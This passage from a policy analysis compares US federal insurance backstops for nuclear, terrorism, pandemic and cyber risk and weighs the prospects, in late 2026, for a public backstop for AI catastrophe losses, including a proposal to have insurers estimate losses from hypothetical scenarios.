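| Insurer's deductible | 20 percent of premiums | 5 percent of premiums |
| Federal share above the deductible | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| Annual cap | $100 billion | $750 billion |
| Treasury's share of a $2 billion loss, for an insurer with $1 billion of premiums | $1.44 billion | $1.85 billion |

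Retailers, corporate risk managers and the broker Marsh supported the bill. The main insurance trade groups did not want even this small share of the risk, because in a pandemic nearly every customer claims at once. One of them, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, estimated that small businesses alone were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month. At those rates, the bill's $750 billion would have run out in less than three months.

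The association and two other trade groups proposed that businesses buy cover from the federal government instead. Insurers would help sell it but bear none of the losses. The insurer Chubb suggested a compromise in which insurers would start with a small share of the risk and gradually take on more.

Congress therefore had several plans but no agreement on whether insurers should risk any money. It also had little reason to hurry, because it was already paying businesses directly. The Paycheck Protection Program started before Maloney introduced her bill and eventually lent about $800 billion, most of which the government forgave. Insurance against future pandemics would not have helped businesses that had already closed in this one. A House subcommittee held a hearing in November 2020, but neither the bill nor a new version in 2021 received a committee vote.

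Improvised aid removed much of the pressure for a permanent scheme. The same could happen with AI if Congress quickly compensated the victims of a first disaster and then lost interest in preparing for a second.

### Four years of studying cyber risk

In June 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks on critical infrastructure warranted a federal insurance response. Both agencies agreed. The Treasury asked for public comments that September and received dozens.

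The work has moved slowly since then. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a GAO statement to Congress, reports that the Treasury decided in March 2024 to explore what form a federal response should take. The statement's summary says the Treasury had completed its initial assessment by then, but the main text says the assessment had only begun. In April 2025, the Treasury still had no date for finishing, and GAO's recommendations remained open that September. The Federal Insurance Office's June 2026 report on terrorism insurance calls for further evaluation of catastrophic cyber risk but does not recommend a program.

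Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* argues against a program. Governments usually step in when gaps in insurance threaten to stop economic activity. Before the First World War, for example, British insurers considered excluding war losses from shipping policies, which could have halted sea trade, so the government agreed to pay for merchant ships that the enemy sank. By contrast, no retailer has closed its website because its cyber policy excludes war.

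This is a good explanation of why Congress has not acted, but a weaker argument against acting. A company that keeps trading without insurance may be accepting a risk that could bankrupt it. The argument is weaker still for AI, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer may keep operating without insurance because it would not bear the whole loss.

Insurers and their customers have also disagreed about what a cyber backstop should cover. Lawfare reports that the insurance market Lloyd's of London wanted it to cover only infrastructure failures and state-backed attacks, while a risk managers' association wanted it to cover every sector. By 2026, the dispute was over whether to have a backstop at all. In comments to the Treasury, state insurance regulators and two large insurance trade groups said the cyber insurance market was still developing. An insurer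 of energy companies and an association of building owners preferred a separate federal program to adapting the terrorism program.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies submitted the most detailed proposal. The proposal keeps the terrorism program's retentions, cost sharing, cap and recoupment but replaces certification with an automatic trigger based on industry losses. The foundation favors recoupment at first because nobody has the data to set a premium in advance. To take part, insurers would have to share anonymized data that the government could use to learn which security measures work. The foundation asked the Treasury to recommend such a program in its June report, but the Treasury did not.

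The foundation concedes that cyber insurance is not in the "dire straits" that terrorism insurance was in by 2002. Total American cyber premiums fell by about 7 percent in 2024, largely because prices were falling. In 2001, by contrast, insurers were refusing to sell terrorism cover.

### What the enacted programs had in common

Four conditions might explain why Congress acted in some cases but not others: a visible halt in building or lending, an industry that agrees on a plan, a low apparent cost to taxpayers, and an existing program to copy.

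| Case | Did missing insurance block activity? | Did industry agree? | Did it look cheap? | Was there a template? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, enacted 1957 | Yes, companies threatened to stay out | Yes | Yes | No close one |
| Terrorism, enacted 2002 | Yes | Mostly | Fairly, because of recoupment | Yes, Britain's Pool Re |
| Pandemics, not enacted | No, the virus and the closures did | No | No | Yes, the terrorism program |
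| Cyber, not enacted | No | No | Fairly, with recoupment | Yes, the terrorism program |

A backstop can evidently be enacted without a template, and having a template is not enough. A low apparent cost may help, but it has not been enough for cyber. Blocked activity and agreement within the industry match the outcome in all four cases. Four cases are too few to show which matters more, and blocked activity may well produce the agreement. In 2002, for example, insurers wanted protection from losses they could not bear, developers wanted loans, and one law could give both groups what they needed.

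Other programs provide mixed support for the idea that backstops are enacted when an activity halts. Congress created the vaccine fund when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, which fits. Flood insurance doesn't fit, because people kept building on floodplains without it. Congress may have seen it as a way to save money, since the government was already paying to repair flooded buildings. A halt in activity therefore makes a backstop much more likely but isn't strictly necessary.

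### Prospects in the United States in late 2026

As of mid-October 2026, no bill before Congress appears to create a public backstop for AI losses, and no committee appears to have held a hearing on one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the pending bills, which deal with audits, shutdown controls, standards for AI agents and a ban on superintelligence.

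The FRONTIER Act, which now contains the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act draft, comes closest to a foundation for a backstop. It would create the audits and incident reports that a public insurer would need, but no insurance. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hopes for a hearing in November and says a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to start again.

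AI does not yet meet the condition that seems to matter most, which is that a lack of insurance holds back economic activity. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers despite the shortage of liability cover, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares while warning investors that it may not be able to buy enough cover. CSIS argues that the insurers' retreat threatens to slow AI adoption, but that is mostly a prediction. Legislators would have a concrete problem to respond to if, for example, banks stopped lending to hospitals whose liability policies excluded AI.

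The industry is also divided. The Hindustan Times reports that unnamed industry officials have called for a federal backstop. Marsh is fighting AI exclusions, while other parts of the industry are preparing to use them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort but did not want it writing the company's policies.

The administration is relying on lawsuits to keep developers careful. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue existing liability law would work better than new rules. Some people in government and industry oppose a liability shield because the prospect of paying damages makes developers manage their risks, according to Mondaq. A backstop need not be a shield, since developers could remain liable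 for everything they can afford. But if the public layer started too low, it would spare them much of that cost, and opponents could fairly call it a bailout.

Stronger liability could eventually create demand for a backstop. Eastland reports that courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so developers don't know how much cover they need. On 7 October, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). If courts or Congress made developers clearly liable for catastrophes, investors might insist on insurance that no company would sell. Developers and insurers would then have a common reason to lobby for federal help, as property owners and insurers did in 2002.

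The White House accord of 29 September does not provide that help. The president and six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and contains no promise to pay victims. Sacks has suggested that insurers could enforce it indirectly. If employees reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability for it. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage reports.

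Congress could also add an AI backstop to the terrorism program's renewal, since the House and Senate still have to agree on a text. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes the renewal as an opportunity to debate whether the program could work for cyberterrorism. But insurers and property owners want a quick renewal and would probably resist an AI amendment that delayed it. If Congress extends the program to 2034 without one, it may not have another such deadline for years.

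### Acting early or waiting for a disaster

The best argument for waiting is that Congress knows too little to set sensible terms. The nuclear program partly supports this argument, because Congress set the 1957 limit far below the government's worst-case estimate and did not raise it for 25 years.

Waiting may not solve this problem, because a few more years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about how likely one is. A catastrophe could also happen during the wait. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 5 percent.

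A law passed in haste can also have bad terms. After September 11, Congress gave airlines up to $5 billion in cash without taking any stock in return. Even after 14 months of work on the terrorism program, Congress charged insurers no premium in advance and required no security measures from the businesses they covered. The nuclear law, by contrast, was passed before any commercial reactor had failed, and it required the industry to accept an independent safety review.

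An early AI backstop law might not win as many concessions from developers as the nuclear backstop won from reactor builders. Reactor builders accepted conditions because they needed protection before they would invest. AI developers are already investing without it, so they would have little reason to accept audits and premiums in exchange for a backstop. Congress would have more leverage if it required developers to buy catastrophe insurance, because they would then need a public layer to make that insurance affordable.

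An expiry date would limit the damage if an AI backstop began with bad terms. Congress initially authorized the terrorism program for only three years, and Naamane reports that each renewal through 2015 reduced the federal government's exposure. The insurer's deductible rose from 7 percent of premiums in 2003 to 20 percent, and the loss needed to trigger payment rose from $5 million to $200 million. A broker and an industry association told GAO that insurers could adjust because the changes were gradual and expected. No attacks were certified in these years, so tightening the terms was easier than it would have been after a large claim. Still, this record suggests that a temporary AI law would be better than a permanent one or none.

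### Asking insurers to estimate imaginary disasters

Congress could also start with an exercise that commits no money to victims. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose adapting the terrorism program's annual data call, in which the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them.

In the Ashburn scenario of 2026, terrorists crashed a cargo plane full of fuel into the data centers while others attacked a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specified where the plane hit, what kinds of buildings it damaged, and that cloud service would return within a week. Insurers then worked out which of their policies would have to pay and how the total would be divided among themselves, their reinsurers and the government. A contractor combined their answers so that the Treasury could not see any one insurer's figures. Carpenter and colleagues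 estimate that the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

For AI, the Treasury might use the earlier example of a faulty update that makes accounting agents overpay suppliers. Suppose insurers estimated their losses at $30 billion, including $20 billion under policies that never mention AI. Congress would then know that if insurers excluded AI from those policies, businesses could face another $20 billion of uninsured losses. It could also see whether private insurers could survive the event, which would help it decide the level of losses at which public coverage should start.

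The exercise would reveal much less about how often such disasters might happen. Insurers estimate the cost of a scenario that the Treasury has already chosen, so their estimates can help set the size of a public layer but not its premium. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. That seems optimistic, because insurers in the terrorism exercise estimate the cost of an attack but not its likelihood.

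Liability losses would also be difficult to estimate. The Federal Insurance Office has asked about liability policies in only one of its terrorism scenarios, in 2020, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. Lawsuits could account for most of a frontier AI developer's losses, so an AI scenario would have to state which companies courts held liable, and perhaps ask insurers to repeat their estimates under different rulings. Insurers that hoped for free federal reinsurance might also exaggerate their estimates, so the Treasury would need outside modelers to check them.

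These problems limit what the results could prove, but the exercise is cheap enough to try. The Treasury could probably start under its existing powers by making its next terrorism scenario an attack planned with an AI model's help. Accidental AI failures fall outside the terrorism program, so including them would require either volunteers or new authority from Congress. The Treasury's first terrorism data call, in 2016, was voluntary, and it made participation mandatory a year later.
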